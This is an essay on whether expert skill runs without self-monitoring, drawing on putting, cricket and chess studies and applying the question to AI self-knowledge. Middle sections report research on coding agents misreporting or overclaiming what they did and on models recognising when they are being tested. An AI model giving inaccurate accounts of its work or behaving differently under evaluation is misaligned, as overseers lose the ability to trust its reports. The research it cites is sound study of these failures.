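# Expert skill that runs without self-monitoring and is disrupted by it

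## Skill, self-monitoring and the question about AI

Expert skill is the ability, built up over long practice, to do something difficult quickly and reliably. People who have it often struggle to explain how they do it, and some perform worse when they pay attention to the details. Some psychologists and philosophers hold that skill at its best runs without the performer monitoring it, while others hold that experts monitor and steer their performance throughout. This disagreement bears on whether a very capable artificial intelligence has to know much about itself.

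Much of the laboratory evidence comes from golf. In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002), Beilock, Carr and colleagues had 21 experienced golfers putt at a square of red tape on an indoor green, from 1.2 to 1.5 metres away. Their practice putts stopped an average of 15.1 cm from the target. When they putted while listening to a series of tones and calling out whenever they heard a particular one, the average was 13.7 cm, which is not reliably different. When the experimenters told them to monitor the swing and say "stop" at the exact moment the club head came to rest, the average was 19.4 cm. Some golfers did the tone task first and others did the swing task first.

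*Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, by Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson, describes and criticises an earlier experiment by Beilock and Carr. Golfers wrote down their last putt in enough detail for a friend to repeat it, and the experts listed about two fewer steps of the stroke than the novices did. So the typical expert in these studies putts well, describes the putt in less detail than a novice would, and putts worse when told to monitor the stroke.

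### The terms

A practised process is automatic when it runs quickly, with little effort, and without step-by-step conscious control, as in typing or riding a bicycle. Because the term "automaticity" covers several features, Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, advises writers to specify which they mean. A process may be fast, need little attention, run outside awareness, or continue despite attempts to stop it, and evidence for one of these features does not establish the others. Starting a movement automatically also differs from carrying it out automatically. *Two facets of automaticity*, which draws on five datasets and 1,065 participants, found the two inversely related. A golfer can therefore make a putting stroke automatically while deliberately choosing where to aim.

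Working memory is the limited capacity for holding and manipulating information during a task. Solving a puzzle like the Tower of Hanoi requires a lot of it, while recognising a friend's face requires almost none. In *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?*, Bermúdez uses working memory to distinguish reflective processes, which require it, from automatic ones, which can run without it.

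Psychologists also distinguish declarative knowledge, which a person can state as facts or rules, from procedural knowledge, which is the ability to do something. On the usual account of learning, a beginner holds the steps of a putt in working memory and attends to them one at a time, and practice gradually replaces this with procedural knowledge that doesn't need such attention. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who said that we can know more than we can tell, introduced the closely related term "tacit knowledge" for what a person shows in performance but cannot fully put into words.

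Philosophers have an older version of the same contrast, between knowing how and knowing that. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that the two are distinct, since a person might know any number of true propositions about cycling and still fall off. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how to do something is simply knowing, of some way of doing it, that it is a way to do it. Mylopoulos (2023), in *Skilled Action and Metacognitive Control*, thinks the debate has since moved from what experts know to how they control what they do, which includes the role of self-monitoring.

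Self-monitoring means attending to one's own performance as it happens, in order to check or control it. The golfers who said "stop" only partly fit this definition, because they attended to the stroke on someone else's instructions and noticed nothing they could use to correct it.

### Four things an agent might know about itself

An agent's self-model, its representation of itself, may cover its mechanism (the machinery that produces its behaviour), its execution (the steps it is taking now), its abilities (what it can do and how reliably) or its situation (who and where it is, and who oversees it). An agent can know a lot about some of these and very little about others, so "self-knowledge" is too broad a term for whatever the golfer is missing.

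The mechanism behind a golfer's skill is neurons and muscles, and golfers know almost nothing about how theirs work. Even neuroscientists do not know all the details of how their own brains work, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out. In a language model, the counterpart is the weights, which are numbers fixed in training, and the activations computed from them as the model runs. Researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the total while a parallel path computes the exact last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, but learned its own method from having to get sums right. People do something similar. In experiments by Nisbett and Wilson, cited in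 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were not the real causes.

Researchers disagree about whether language models can observe their own processing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted activation patterns representing particular concepts into Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a control in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four open-weight models frequently reported this as tampering too, which suggests that they detect something unusual but not its source. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude models Lindsey tested,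 so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Training may also affect this ability. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether models can learn to describe their internal workings accurately.

Execution is easier to observe from outside. For a golfer, it consists of taking the club back, swinging through and bringing it to rest. Athletes can be vague about their own execution, and are sometimes wrong about it. Bermúdez quotes the basketball player Larry Bird, who said he had often passed the ball and realised it only a moment later. He also describes cricket batters, who learn to keep their eyes on the ball and believe that they do. Eye-tracking shows that their gaze jumps ahead to where the ball will bounce, and that better batters make this jump faster.

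An AI agent that writes software opens files, edits them and runs tests by calling tools, and the surrounding software logs every call. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these logs with the final messages in which agents described their own work, across 5,851 sessions with real developers. The messages referred to about one action in eleven, which shows little by itself because a summary is supposed to leave things out. But the further an agent's actions had strayed from its stated plan, the more its report leaned towards the plan.

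Some reports are also false. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up nearly 23% of the episodes of misalignment between agent and developer. When an agent overclaims, its context (the text the model is working from) already contains the tool records that contradict the claim. An agent can therefore misreport what it did even though, unlike a golfer after a stroke, it has a transcript to consult.

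Knowing how likely one is to succeed at a task is different from knowing how one performs it. A good golfer knows roughly how often a two-metre putt goes in, even if she knows nothing about how her stroke works. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models to estimate their chance of solving a coding task before they tried it. Every model was overconfident, although most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. The researchers then offered the models contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but overconfidence in those estimates made the decisions worse. Models can also be overconfident after finishing a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026),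 Gemini agents reviewing completed tasks predicted a success rate of 77% when the true rate was 22%.

Training helps an agent predict its own failures, at least in simple settings. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for stating a confidence that matches how the whole task turns out. In a simulated household environment, the method cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could identify the tasks it would fail from the first step, but it had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task.

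That leaves knowledge of one's situation, which for the golfer includes the hole, the score, the people watching and what the putt is worth. The putting experiments give no reason to think that experts are unaware of any of this. In AI research, the corresponding term is situational awareness, which *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) defines, following Laine and colleagues, as the ability to reason about one's own context, deployment setting and role. It includes knowing whether one is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's activations. In every model the probe could distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows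 that the information is present inside the model, but it takes further experiments to determine whether the model acts on it.

Not all AI researchers divide the subject this way. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, treats knowledge of one's own limits as separate from situational awareness. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) puts both on a single five-level scale, which runs from recognising that one is an AI, through understanding one's training, to predicting one's own behaviour and the limits of one's reasoning. This scale fits the golfer badly, because a golfer can know exactly where they stand in a tournament and be quite wrong about what their eyes are doing.

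### Lack, non-use and harm

The remark that experts do not know what they are doing conflates three claims: that experts lack explicit knowledge of their own performance, that they have this knowledge but do not use it while performing, and that using it makes them perform worse. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the golf studies support some of them better than others.

The argument that experts lack knowledge of what they do rests on those thin written accounts. Arsal and colleagues object that Beilock and Carr asked golfers to explain a putt to a friend, in writing and after a delay, so a short account may reflect what the golfers thought worth explaining or had already forgotten. This is a good objection, and even a real gap in a golfer's memory of one putt would not show that the golfer is ignorant about putting.

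The claim that experts do not monitor themselves has better support. Golfers who were busy listening for tones putted no worse, so their strokes evidently did not need all of their attention. But when Arsal and colleagues had 52 golfers think aloud while putting, the more skilled group voiced more thoughts than the less skilled group. The groups did not differ significantly in how many of those thoughts concerned the mechanics of the stroke. Experts seem to think as they putt, but their extra thoughts seem to be mostly about things other than how the club moves.

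The 19.4 cm average is the obvious evidence that self-monitoring harms expert performance. The same result counts against the idea that experts lack access to their own movements. The golfers forgot to say "stop" on only about 3% of putts, so they could monitor at least this part of the stroke when they wanted to, but they could not attend to it and putt as well as usual. The effect also depends on how practised the movement is. In a second experiment by Beilock and colleagues, experienced right-footed footballers dribbled through a slalom. With the right foot they did better when distracted than when attending to the foot, and with the weaker left foot they did better when attending to it. Arsal and colleagues add that the experimenters, not the golfers, chose what to monitor. Experts choosing for themselves might monitor something more useful.

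Bermúdez similarly separates the phenomena that writers cite against reflection in skill. Bird's delayed realisation is "expertise-induced amnesia", and the batters' mistaken belief is "expert confabulation". Both bear on whether skill runs without self-monitoring. Choking, which means performing clearly below one's usual level because the stakes or the scrutiny are high, bears on whether self-monitoring disrupts skill, but only if self-directed attention causes the choking.

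### Why the question arises for AI

Some people who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe assume that sufficiently capable agents will model themselves and their circumstances. Joe Carlsmith's argument, for instance, requires agents that plan using a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining or keeping power would lead to. Human experts look like a counterexample. If the best golfers can play without a model of what they are doing, perhaps the best artificial agents can also act without one, and with less danger to everyone else. Similarly, Barkan and colleagues say that the poor knowledge their tested models have of their own abilities limits the risk from several kinds of misalignment, though they warn that this could change quickly.

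The strength of the counterexample depends on what the golfer doesn't know. An argument that requires an agent to understand its situation is not weakened if the agent cannot describe its own mechanism. The understanding may not need to be explicit either. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) attributes to Ajeya Cotra the view that partial, implicit inference about context can be enough to change what a system decides. If so, tacit knowledge of its situation would be enough for a system to cause problems.

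### Automatism and cognitivism

Mylopoulos calls the two positions on human skill automatism and cognitivism. Automatism is the view that, in familiar and predictable conditions, skilled action is driven mainly by automatic motor processes, without conscious reflection, deliberation or attention to what one is doing. Cognitivism is the view that cognitive control, in the form of focus, monitoring or reasoning, is essential to skilled action even in those conditions. Both sides accept that practice makes much of a skill automatic and that experts have to think in unfamiliar conditions.

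Automatists and cognitivists disagree about what happens to the attention that practice frees. Automatists think the expert no longer needs it for the task, while cognitivists think the expert uses it for higher-level parts of the performance, such as reading the wind, choosing the shot and keeping the goal in mind. They also disagree about whether familiar tasks become easy. Cognitivists argue that some actions stay difficult however often one has done them, and so never become fully automatic.

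Researchers also disagree about what the harm evidence means, though the camps are closer than their names suggest. Many cognitivists grant that attending to the details of one's movements can ruin a performance, but deny that this is evidence against other kinds of attention. Ericsson's version of the view goes further, holding that experts can still control even the mechanics of a movement, and use that control to adapt and improve. Bermúdez takes a middle position, in which automatic routines produce much of the performance, while an intention that the performer keeps active throughout directs attention and holds the routines together. The field has not converged since. Kimmel (2026), in *The dynamic entanglement of bodily and cognitive aspects of skill*, reviews theories of motor skill and finds both the cognitivist accounts and their embodied rivals, which stress the coupling of perception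 and movement, too limited on their own.

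## The case that expert skill runs without self-monitoring

Automatists accept that experts know a great deal about what they do and learned much of it by thinking hard. They deny that experts need to consult this knowledge, or watch themselves using it, while a familiar performance is going well. In *Getting Sophisticated*, Ivy (2023) compares the expert's knowledge on this view to landing gear, which a plane needs to take off but must retract to fly smoothly. Automatists therefore have to explain how people can act intelligently without thinking about what they are doing, and how practice could make that thinking unnecessary.

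### Intelligence without prior thought

Ryle's main argument was that at least some intelligent acts do not owe their intelligence to an earlier act of thinking. He was opposing what he called the intellectualist legend, the idea that an action is intelligent because the agent first considers a suitable rule and then applies it. On this view, a chess player who makes a good move first considered a maxim, perhaps about keeping her king safe, and then followed it. But people can consider maxims well or badly. She had to pick one that suited the position, out of hundreds that didn't, and apply it sensibly. If picking it was intelligent only because she had first considered a rule for picking maxims, then considering that rule would require a further rule, and so on, and she would never move. Mylopoulos likewise notes that one must first know how to apply a rule correctly.

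Stanley and Williamson reply that people can act on their knowledge of a fact without first considering it. Someone who turns a doorknob uses the knowledge that turning it opens the door, without having to think about it. This reply may save the claim that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, but it doesn't weaken the automatist's position, since it also allows intelligent action without prior thought. A bigger limitation is that Ryle's argument concerns what happens before an action. A golfer might begin a stroke without consulting any rule and still check on it as it goes.

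Polanyi's best-known example is a cyclist keeping their balance. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right steers to the right, and the resulting curve tends to bring the bicycle upright again. In a simplified model, a cyclist leaning at an angle θ and travelling at speed v balances on a curve of radius R when v²/R = g tan θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the same lean therefore requires a curve with four times the radius. Cyclists roughly follow this rule, but hardly any could state it. Learning it wouldn't help a beginner much, because nobody can do the calculation quickly enough to stay upright.

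The cyclist learned to ride and corrects errors along the way, unlike a thrown stone, which also follows a rule of physics but has no tacit knowledge. But the cycling example shows only that a skilled person can be unable to state the rule their behaviour fits. Polanyi's remarks about attention are more relevant to self-monitoring. He distinguished a pianist's focal awareness of the music from their subsidiary awareness of their fingers, and thought that a pianist who focused on their fingers would get confused and might have to stop.

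Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, turned this kind of observation into a theory of how people become experts. Their model, which they published in full in 1986, has five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. In one of their examples, a novice driver changes gear at whatever speed the instructor has specified. The advanced beginner also listens to the engine, a cue that is easy to recognise but hard to define. By the competent stage there are too many cues to follow, so the driver chooses a goal and plans around it. The proficient driver, coming into a wet bend, feels at once that the car is going too fast but still has to decide whether to brake or ease off. The expert eases off the accelerator without having to decide.

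The Dreyfuses also had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own, although the adding should have left him little capacity to analyse the position. This was an informal demonstration with one player, not a controlled experiment, but it uses the same idea as having golfers listen for tones while they putt.

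Many experts describe their own work in similar terms. Bermúdez quotes the chef Niki Nakayama, who says that her mind is "completely shut off" when she plans a dish. She also says that a chef who stops learning is finished, which Bermúdez takes as a sign that more thought is involved than the first remark suggests. An automatist can answer that the learning happens between performances. But if experts are poor judges of their own mental processes, as automatists believe, then their reports of thinking about nothing are weak evidence that they weren't thinking. Barbara Montero and other cognitivists reject the Dreyfuses' description of expert experience altogether.

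### How practice could remove the steps

The Dreyfuses described what changes as a driver improves but said little about the mechanism, which psychologists had been studying for some time. In 1967 Paul Fitts and Michael Posner divided skill learning into three stages. In the cognitive stage, the learner works out what the task requires and attends to each part of it. In the associative stage, the parts become linked and errors disappear. In the autonomous stage, the skill needs less and less conscious control, and other activities interfere with it less. Mylopoulos lists Fitts and Posner's account, along with those of John Anderson and the Dreyfuses, as a source of the automatist picture.

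In 1977, Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider ran the best-known experiments on how a process becomes automatic. People searched displays of characters for targets. In the consistent-mapping condition, targets never appeared among the distractors, the characters people had to ignore. In the varied-mapping condition, characters swapped roles from trial to trial. Logan (1988) reports in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* that such search studies often needed several thousand trials, over 10 to 20 sessions, to produce automaticity. Shiffrin and Schneider counted the process as fully automatic only when searching for more items took no longer. With varied mapping, people typically improved little or not at all.

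After people had practiced consistently with two sets of letters for several sessions, Shiffrin and Schneider switched the sets, so that the old distractors became the targets. Performance fell to the level of the first session, and people needed as many sessions as before to recover. The switch should have done little harm if they had only learned to tell the sets apart. Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that the old targets now attracted attention automatically, even when people needed to look elsewhere. Knowing the new rule was evidently not enough to override the old habit. The results also explain why automatists restrict their claim to familiar, predictable conditions. Practice can make a response automatic only when what people see is consistently related to what they should do.

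Anderson's 1982 theory describes how practice could turn an explicit instruction into a procedure that a person can carry out without recalling the instruction. A beginner stores the instruction as a fact and uses general-purpose rules to interpret it. For example, someone dialling a friend's telephone number at first recalls the number, holds it in working memory, finds the next digit, presses it and returns to the number. Anderson called the change that practice brings "knowledge compilation" and divided it into two processes. Proceduralisation builds the facts into the rules, so that "press the next digit" becomes "press 4" and the person no longer has to recall the number. Composition merges rules that regularly follow one another, so that several presses become one unit. After enough practice, a person may be able to dial the number but struggle to recite it.

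If Anderson is right, experts fail to report the steps because they no longer hold them in working memory. The practised dialler no longer puts the number there, which is what allowed the beginner to report it. But the compiled procedure doesn't erase the original fact, so an expert may still be able to recall the instruction and teach it.

### A race between memories

Logan proposed a different mechanism, in which skill develops through the accumulation of memories and the procedure itself need not improve. A beginner works out each answer by some general method, and each attempt leaves a separate memory. Attending to the same problem again retrieves those memories while the general method also runs, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. For example, children may start by adding 4 and 3 on their fingers and end up remembering that the answer is 7. Logan counts a performance as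 automatic when it relies on retrieving a past solution in a single step.

The theory explains why practice produces large gains at first and small ones later. Suppose someone has N memories of a problem, and each takes a random time to arrive, independently of the others and with the same distribution. Let S(t) be the probability that a given memory has not arrived by time t. The probability that none of the N has arrived is then S(t) multiplied by itself N times, or S(t)^N. Logan works this out for the Weibull distribution, which can take roughly the shape of ordinary reaction times:

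S(t) = exp[−(t/s)^k]

Here s sets the scale of the distribution and k sets its shape. Raising this to the power N gives

S(t)^N = exp[−N(t/s)^k] = exp[−(t / (sN^(−1/k)))^k]

The fastest of N memories therefore has the same kind of distribution as a single memory, with the scale reduced from s to sN^(−1/k). Its mean shrinks by the same factor. If b is the mean time for one memory and c is 1/k, the mean for the fastest of N is bN^(−c). Adding a constant a, for the time it takes to see the problem and make the response, gives the average reaction time:

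RT = a + bN^(−c)

This is a power function of practice. Logan shows that the argument extends beyond the Weibull, because the fastest of N samples from any of a broad class of positive distributions approaches a Weibull distribution as N grows.

If a is 300 milliseconds, b is 1,000 milliseconds and c is 0.5, the average response takes 1,300 milliseconds with one stored memory, 400 (300 + 1,000/10) with 100 memories, and 310 (300 + 1,000/100) with 10,000. Going from 1 memory to 100 saves 900 milliseconds, and the next 9,900 memories save only 90 more. The gains shrink because a second memory has a good chance of being retrieved faster than the first, but the ten-thousandth has to be retrieved faster than all the others. The spread of retrieval times shrinks by the same factor as their mean, so the theory also predicts that performance becomes more consistent at the same rate as it speeds up.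 Logan noted that no other theory of the time made that prediction, and the data from four experiments fitted it reasonably well.

One of those experiments used alphabet arithmetic. People judged whether statements such as "A + 2 = C" were true, where the 2 means counting two letters on from A. Beginners count through the letters, and each count typically adds 400 to 500 milliseconds. Logan's participants saw 80 such problems 72 times each over 12 sessions. By the twelfth session, adding 5 took hardly any longer than adding 2, as expected if people were remembering the answers. In a thirteenth session they switched to letters from the other half of the alphabet, and each count again added about 400 milliseconds. If practice had made them better at counting, the improvement should have carried over to the new letters.

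This theory helps the automatist because it implies that practice removes the steps a person could introspect on, rather than teaching the person to ignore them. Someone who counts from E to J passes through F, G, H and I, and can notice each letter on the way. Someone who remembers that E + 5 = J goes through no intermediate steps. Logan suggests that this may be why automatic processes seem unconscious.

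However, some of Logan's participants knew how they were getting faster. Several said they had deliberately memorised the problems that involved adding 5, because those were the hardest. Gordon Logan, who tried the task first, remembered "G + 5 = L" by his own initials. Reaction times on these problems dropped more steeply after about 24 presentations, which the simple version of the theory did not predict. So even when each retrieval is quick and hidden from awareness, a person may know they are relying on memory and may have chosen to do so.

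Retrieval in Logan's theory also depends on what the person attends to and is trying to do. Each stored instance includes the person's goal at the time, and a different goal can bring back different memories. This is compatible with automatism as long as the goal only starts the process, but not with a version in which the performer's intentions play no part.

It is also unclear how far the theory applies to sport, because two putts are rarely identical, whereas a letter problem can recur exactly. Logan's 1988 version treats each stimulus as either the same as an earlier one or entirely new, and he said it would need changes to deal with similarity.

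### The dispute over the learning curve

Psychologists long treated the power function as a law of practice. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) explains how averaging could have misled them. In 1981, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom found that a power function fitted better than an exponential one in all 15 data sets they examined, but they had averaged each data set across participants. If every individual follows an exponential curve, each trial brings a fixed proportion of the improvement still to come. Fast learners soon reach their limit while slow learners go on improving, so the average has a long tail and looks like a power function, even though no individual's curve does. In 2000, Andrew Heathcote and colleagues fitted individuals separately in 17 data sets, and the exponential function fitted better in most cases.

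Evans and colleagues reanalysed those data, added another set, and allowed for a slow period at the start of learning. An exponential curve with this delay fit most of the tasks best. This counts against Logan's derivation, since the theory predicts a power function for each person. Rickard found a different problem using arithmetic-like tasks. The power law held while people used a multistep method and again while they used memory, but it failed for the two combined. People had switched completely to memory by about the sixtieth exposure to each problem. Rickard concluded that the results did not support Logan's theory and proposed an alternative.

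The automatist's case does not depend on winning this argument about the curve. Rickard's and Logan's accounts both include a shift from working out an answer to remembering it, and that shift would leave an expert with fewer steps to monitor.

### Learning without being able to state the rules

If practice can produce skill without steps that people can report, they should sometimes perform well without being able to explain how. Arthur Reber tested this in 1967 with an artificial grammar, a set of rules for the order in which a few letters could appear in a string. People memorised strings that followed the rules without knowing that any rules existed. Reber then told them that there were rules, but not what they were, and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical. They were right about 79% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, but they could say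 little about the rules. Reber called this implicit learning.

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent found a similar gap in 1984 between controlling a system and explaining it. Their participants ran an imaginary sugar factory, choosing the size of the workforce in each period to keep output near a target of 9,000 tons. With output in thousands of tons and workers in hundreds, the computer used the rule

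output = 2 × workforce − previous output + a random error of −1, 0 or 1

Apart from the error, 900 workers produce 9,000 tons if the last output was 9,000 tons, but 12,000 if it was 6,000. The factory is confusing to run because the same decision has different effects at different times. Practice made people better at reaching the target but not at answering written questions about how the factory worked. Verbal instruction improved their answers but did not change their control of the factory.

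A person who can't state the rule may still know something else that helps, and a questionnaire can easily miss it. In 1994 David Shanks and Mark St John set out two requirements for showing that learning was unconscious. The test of awareness must cover the information people used, and it must be as sensitive as the test of performance. Experiments with Reber's grammar could fail the first requirement, because someone might sort most strings correctly by knowing which pairs of letters tend to occur together, without knowing the diagram. In 1984 Don Dulany and colleagues asked people to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and found that these marks were enough to account for how accurately they had sorted the strings.

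A similar explanation may apply to the sugar factory. Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey found in 1995 that people did best in situations where they had already made a successful choice, as they would if they were remembering instances. Someone who relies on remembered instances doesn't need the general rule that the questions ask for. People who control the factory better also see fewer of its other states, so they have less chance to learn the answers to questions about those states.

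In one of Logan's own experiments, some participants kept switching between two ways of judging the same strings of letters, while others always made the same judgement. Those who switched gained less speed from practice on one of the two tasks, but they were just as accurate when Logan asked how often each string had appeared. They had stored their encounters with the strings and could report on them, although these memories had done less to speed up their responses.

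Defenders of implicit learning can point to some later experiments that asked people how confident they were in each answer. People who said they were guessing still sorted strings better than chance. Patients with amnesia can also learn to sort strings about as well as healthy people, even though they are much worse at recognising the strings they studied. Neither result depends on anyone putting a rule into words. I think the evidence as a whole supports some kind of tacit knowledge, but it doesn't show that people in these tasks had no conscious knowledge.

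 The learners in these tasks had also practised for a session or so, which makes them poor stand-ins for experts.

### What experts remember and believe about their own performance

The first evidence from experts themselves is that the golfers gave little detail about their putts, which Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr called expertise-induced amnesia. Bermúdez describes how automatists argue from this evidence. Reflecting on an action uses working memory, and people can usually report what has been in working memory. So if experts can't report how they controlled an action, they probably didn't control it by reflecting.

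Beilock and Carr also asked golfers how one putts in general, and the experts gave fuller descriptions than the novices did. The experts could explain plenty about putting, and their amnesia was for particular putts. Beilock and Carr also gave golfers a putter with a bent, oddly weighted shaft. Experts using this club described their putts in more detail, as one would expect if the unfamiliar club forced them to attend to the stroke again.

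Logan's theory allows another explanation for experts' poor memory of their putts. On this account, experts store each putt as a novice would but have trouble retrieving it. A golfer who has made tens of thousands of putts has to pick out one memory from many similar ones, which Logan compares to finding a particular tree in a forest. A putt with a strange club would be easier to recall because few other memories resemble it. If this explanation is right, an expert's poor memory of a putt doesn't show that the expert wasn't paying attention to it or monitoring it at the time.

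Bermúdez's example of expert confabulation is cricket batters, who seem to hold a false belief about where they look. Poor memory alone would not explain that belief. The evidence that their gaze leaves the ball comes from Michael Land and Peter McLeod, who recorded the eye movements of only three batters: a professional, a good amateur and a weaker amateur.

*The Head Tracks and Gaze Predicts* (Mann, Spratford and Abernethy, 2013) found that the best batters may be less mistaken than this suggests. The study compared two batters who had each played more than 70 international matches with two club players, all facing balls travelling at 33.3 metres per second. The elite batters' eyes did leave the ball in flight, and usually jumped ahead twice, first to the bounce and then to the point where the bat would meet the ball. Depending on where the ball bounced, the elite batters were looking at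 the point of contact in 80% to 100% of trials, and the club players in 0% to 70%. Justin Langer, a former Australian batter, had told the researchers that he saw markings on the ball as it hit the bat, and the results make such reports more believable. The elite batters also turned their heads to follow the ball for most of its flight, which might help explain why a batter would feel that they had never stopped watching it.

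Mann and colleagues tested only two elite batters. Their eye-tracker recorded one frame every 40 milliseconds, so they could judge roughly where a batter was looking but not whether the ball was at the exact centre of vision. Even so, "expert confabulation" seems too strong a term for a belief that is wrong about the middle of the ball's flight but approximately right about the end.

The part that is wrong still supports the automatist's case. At that speed the ball covers the 17.7 metres to the batter in a little over half a second, and earlier work cited by Mann and colleagues found that skilled batters need at least 190 milliseconds to adjust to an unexpected bounce. That leaves very little time for batters to notice where their eyes are and decide where to send them next. Their eyes jump to the right place anyway, even though they may sincerely believe that their eyes never left the ball.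 Batting well evidently does not require an accurate picture of one's own eye movements, although a batter who lacks one may still be keeping close track of the bowler, the fielders and the state of the game.

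## The case that experts monitor and steer what they do

Batters who are wrong about where their eyes go can still know exactly what the bowler is trying to do. Cognitivists argue that experts use this kind of knowledge throughout a performance. The best-known defender of this view is Barbara Montero, a philosopher who danced ballet professionally before university.

### The just-do-it principle

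Montero (2016) argues in *Thought in Action* that expert action generally is, and ought to be, thoughtful and effortful. She opposes what she calls the "just-do-it principle". According to her definition of the principle, quoted in Holt's review of the book, when all is going well, experts perform at or near their best without planning, predicting, deliberating, monitoring their actions, consciously controlling them or even trying. Also according to the principle, such processes interfere with performance, so experts should avoid them.

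Montero separates the descriptive claim, that experts at their best perform without thought, from the interference claim, that thinking makes them perform worse, because one could be true and the other false. If golfers never thought while putting, but thinking would do them no harm, only the descriptive claim would be true. Coaches who tell players to stop thinking are relying on the interference claim.

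Montero's own principle, "cognition-in-action", is that experts at their best frequently use some of the processes on the list, and that these do not generally interfere with performance. Because it covers only some of the processes, the principle is much easier to defend than it first appears. A grandmaster who plans three moves ahead is a counterexample to just-do-it even if she never pays attention to how she is playing. Evidence for Montero's principle is therefore not always evidence of self-monitoring, which is only one of the many processes listed. Holt notes that Montero admits cognition-in-action and just-do-it may differ mainly in emphasis.

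Much of her evidence against the descriptive claim comes from experts' accounts of their own minds. She thinks we should accept such accounts as evidence, though not as proof, unless there is a good reason to doubt them. The cricket batters were mistaken about where their eyes were pointing. An automatist will call this a good reason for doubt, but people could make that mistake and still be right about what they were thinking.

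In an interview with Richard Marshall, Montero also describes an experiment in which she asked four strong chess players, one of them a retired international master, to think aloud during lightning chess, where each player has one minute for the whole game. All four doubted that they could talk and play at that speed. Once the clocks started, they talked almost without a break about their reasons for their moves, whereas Hubert Dreyfus held that the position on the board draws an experienced master directly to a good move. The players felt that they played as well as usual, though Montero says the experiment was too coarse to show whether talking slowed them slightly.

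This seems to conflict with the Dreyfuses' demonstration, in which Julio Kaplan played well at five seconds a move while adding up numbers. But both results could be right. Montero's players had conscious thoughts about their moves, and Kaplan played well with little capacity for such thoughts. A player might see a good move immediately and find the reason for it half a second later. Thinking aloud can show that players have conscious thoughts during fast chess, but to show that their moves depend on those thoughts, researchers would have to prevent the thoughts and see whether play got worse.

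Montero disputes the interference claim. She points out that thinking and playing badly may go together because playing badly makes people stop and think. She also believes the just-do-it view is popular partly because expert performances often look effortless, an impression dancers work hard to create. These points weaken the everyday evidence for interference, but they do not explain why golfers in an experiment putted worse after the experimenters told them to monitor their swing.

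### Everyday skill and professional skill

Montero limits her claims to people like professional athletes, performing artists and grandmasters. She agrees with Dreyfus that someone can drive round a corner and stop at a light while thinking about something else. But she objects to treating a professional's performance as a harder version of the same thing.

Montero argues that driving differs from expert skill because most people stop trying to improve once they can drive well enough, while experts never stop. According to Arsal and colleagues, Ericsson similarly holds that people are happy to tie their shoelaces automatically because it saves effort, but that experts deliberately resist automaticity because they need to be aware of a performance to evaluate and change it. Montero adds that someone who performs automatically does the same thing every night, and that audiences notice something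 is missing.

Montero therefore defines experts as people who have done about ten or more years of deliberate practice and are still passionate about improving. Holt objects that this leaves out people late in their careers who work hard just to slow their decline. The definition also favors Montero's argument, because people who have stopped thinking about their technique may no longer count as experts. But it doesn't settle the matter, since someone could think hard in daily practice and still perform without thinking.

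The definition also affects which experiments are relevant. Bermúdez points out that the "experts" in one of Beilock's putting studies were school and college students who had at least two years of high-school team golf or a handicap below 8. By Montero's standard they were good golfers but not experts. Arsal and colleagues tested skilled golfers who come closer to that standard, with an average of 11 years' experience and about 12 hours of golf a week, but these golfers were students too.

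Montero thinks experts usually attend consciously to some aspect of their performance, which might be as general as its speed or as specific as the rotation of the hips, while the rest runs by itself. She doesn't give a general account of which aspects need attention.

### How Mesh divides the work

Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016) propose an account called Mesh in *Cognition in Skilled Action*. On this account, cognitive control contributes to almost all skilled action, mainly to strategy, and contributes more as the task gets harder.

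On one account, skilled action involves three levels of control. Strategic control sets the overall plan, such as a tennis player's decision to stay at the back of the court. Situation control selects an action that suits the circumstances, such as coming to the net because the opponent has also stayed back. Implementation control carries out the action, including the angle and force of the volley. As skill develops, strategic and situation control remain largely cognitive, while implementation becomes largely automatic.

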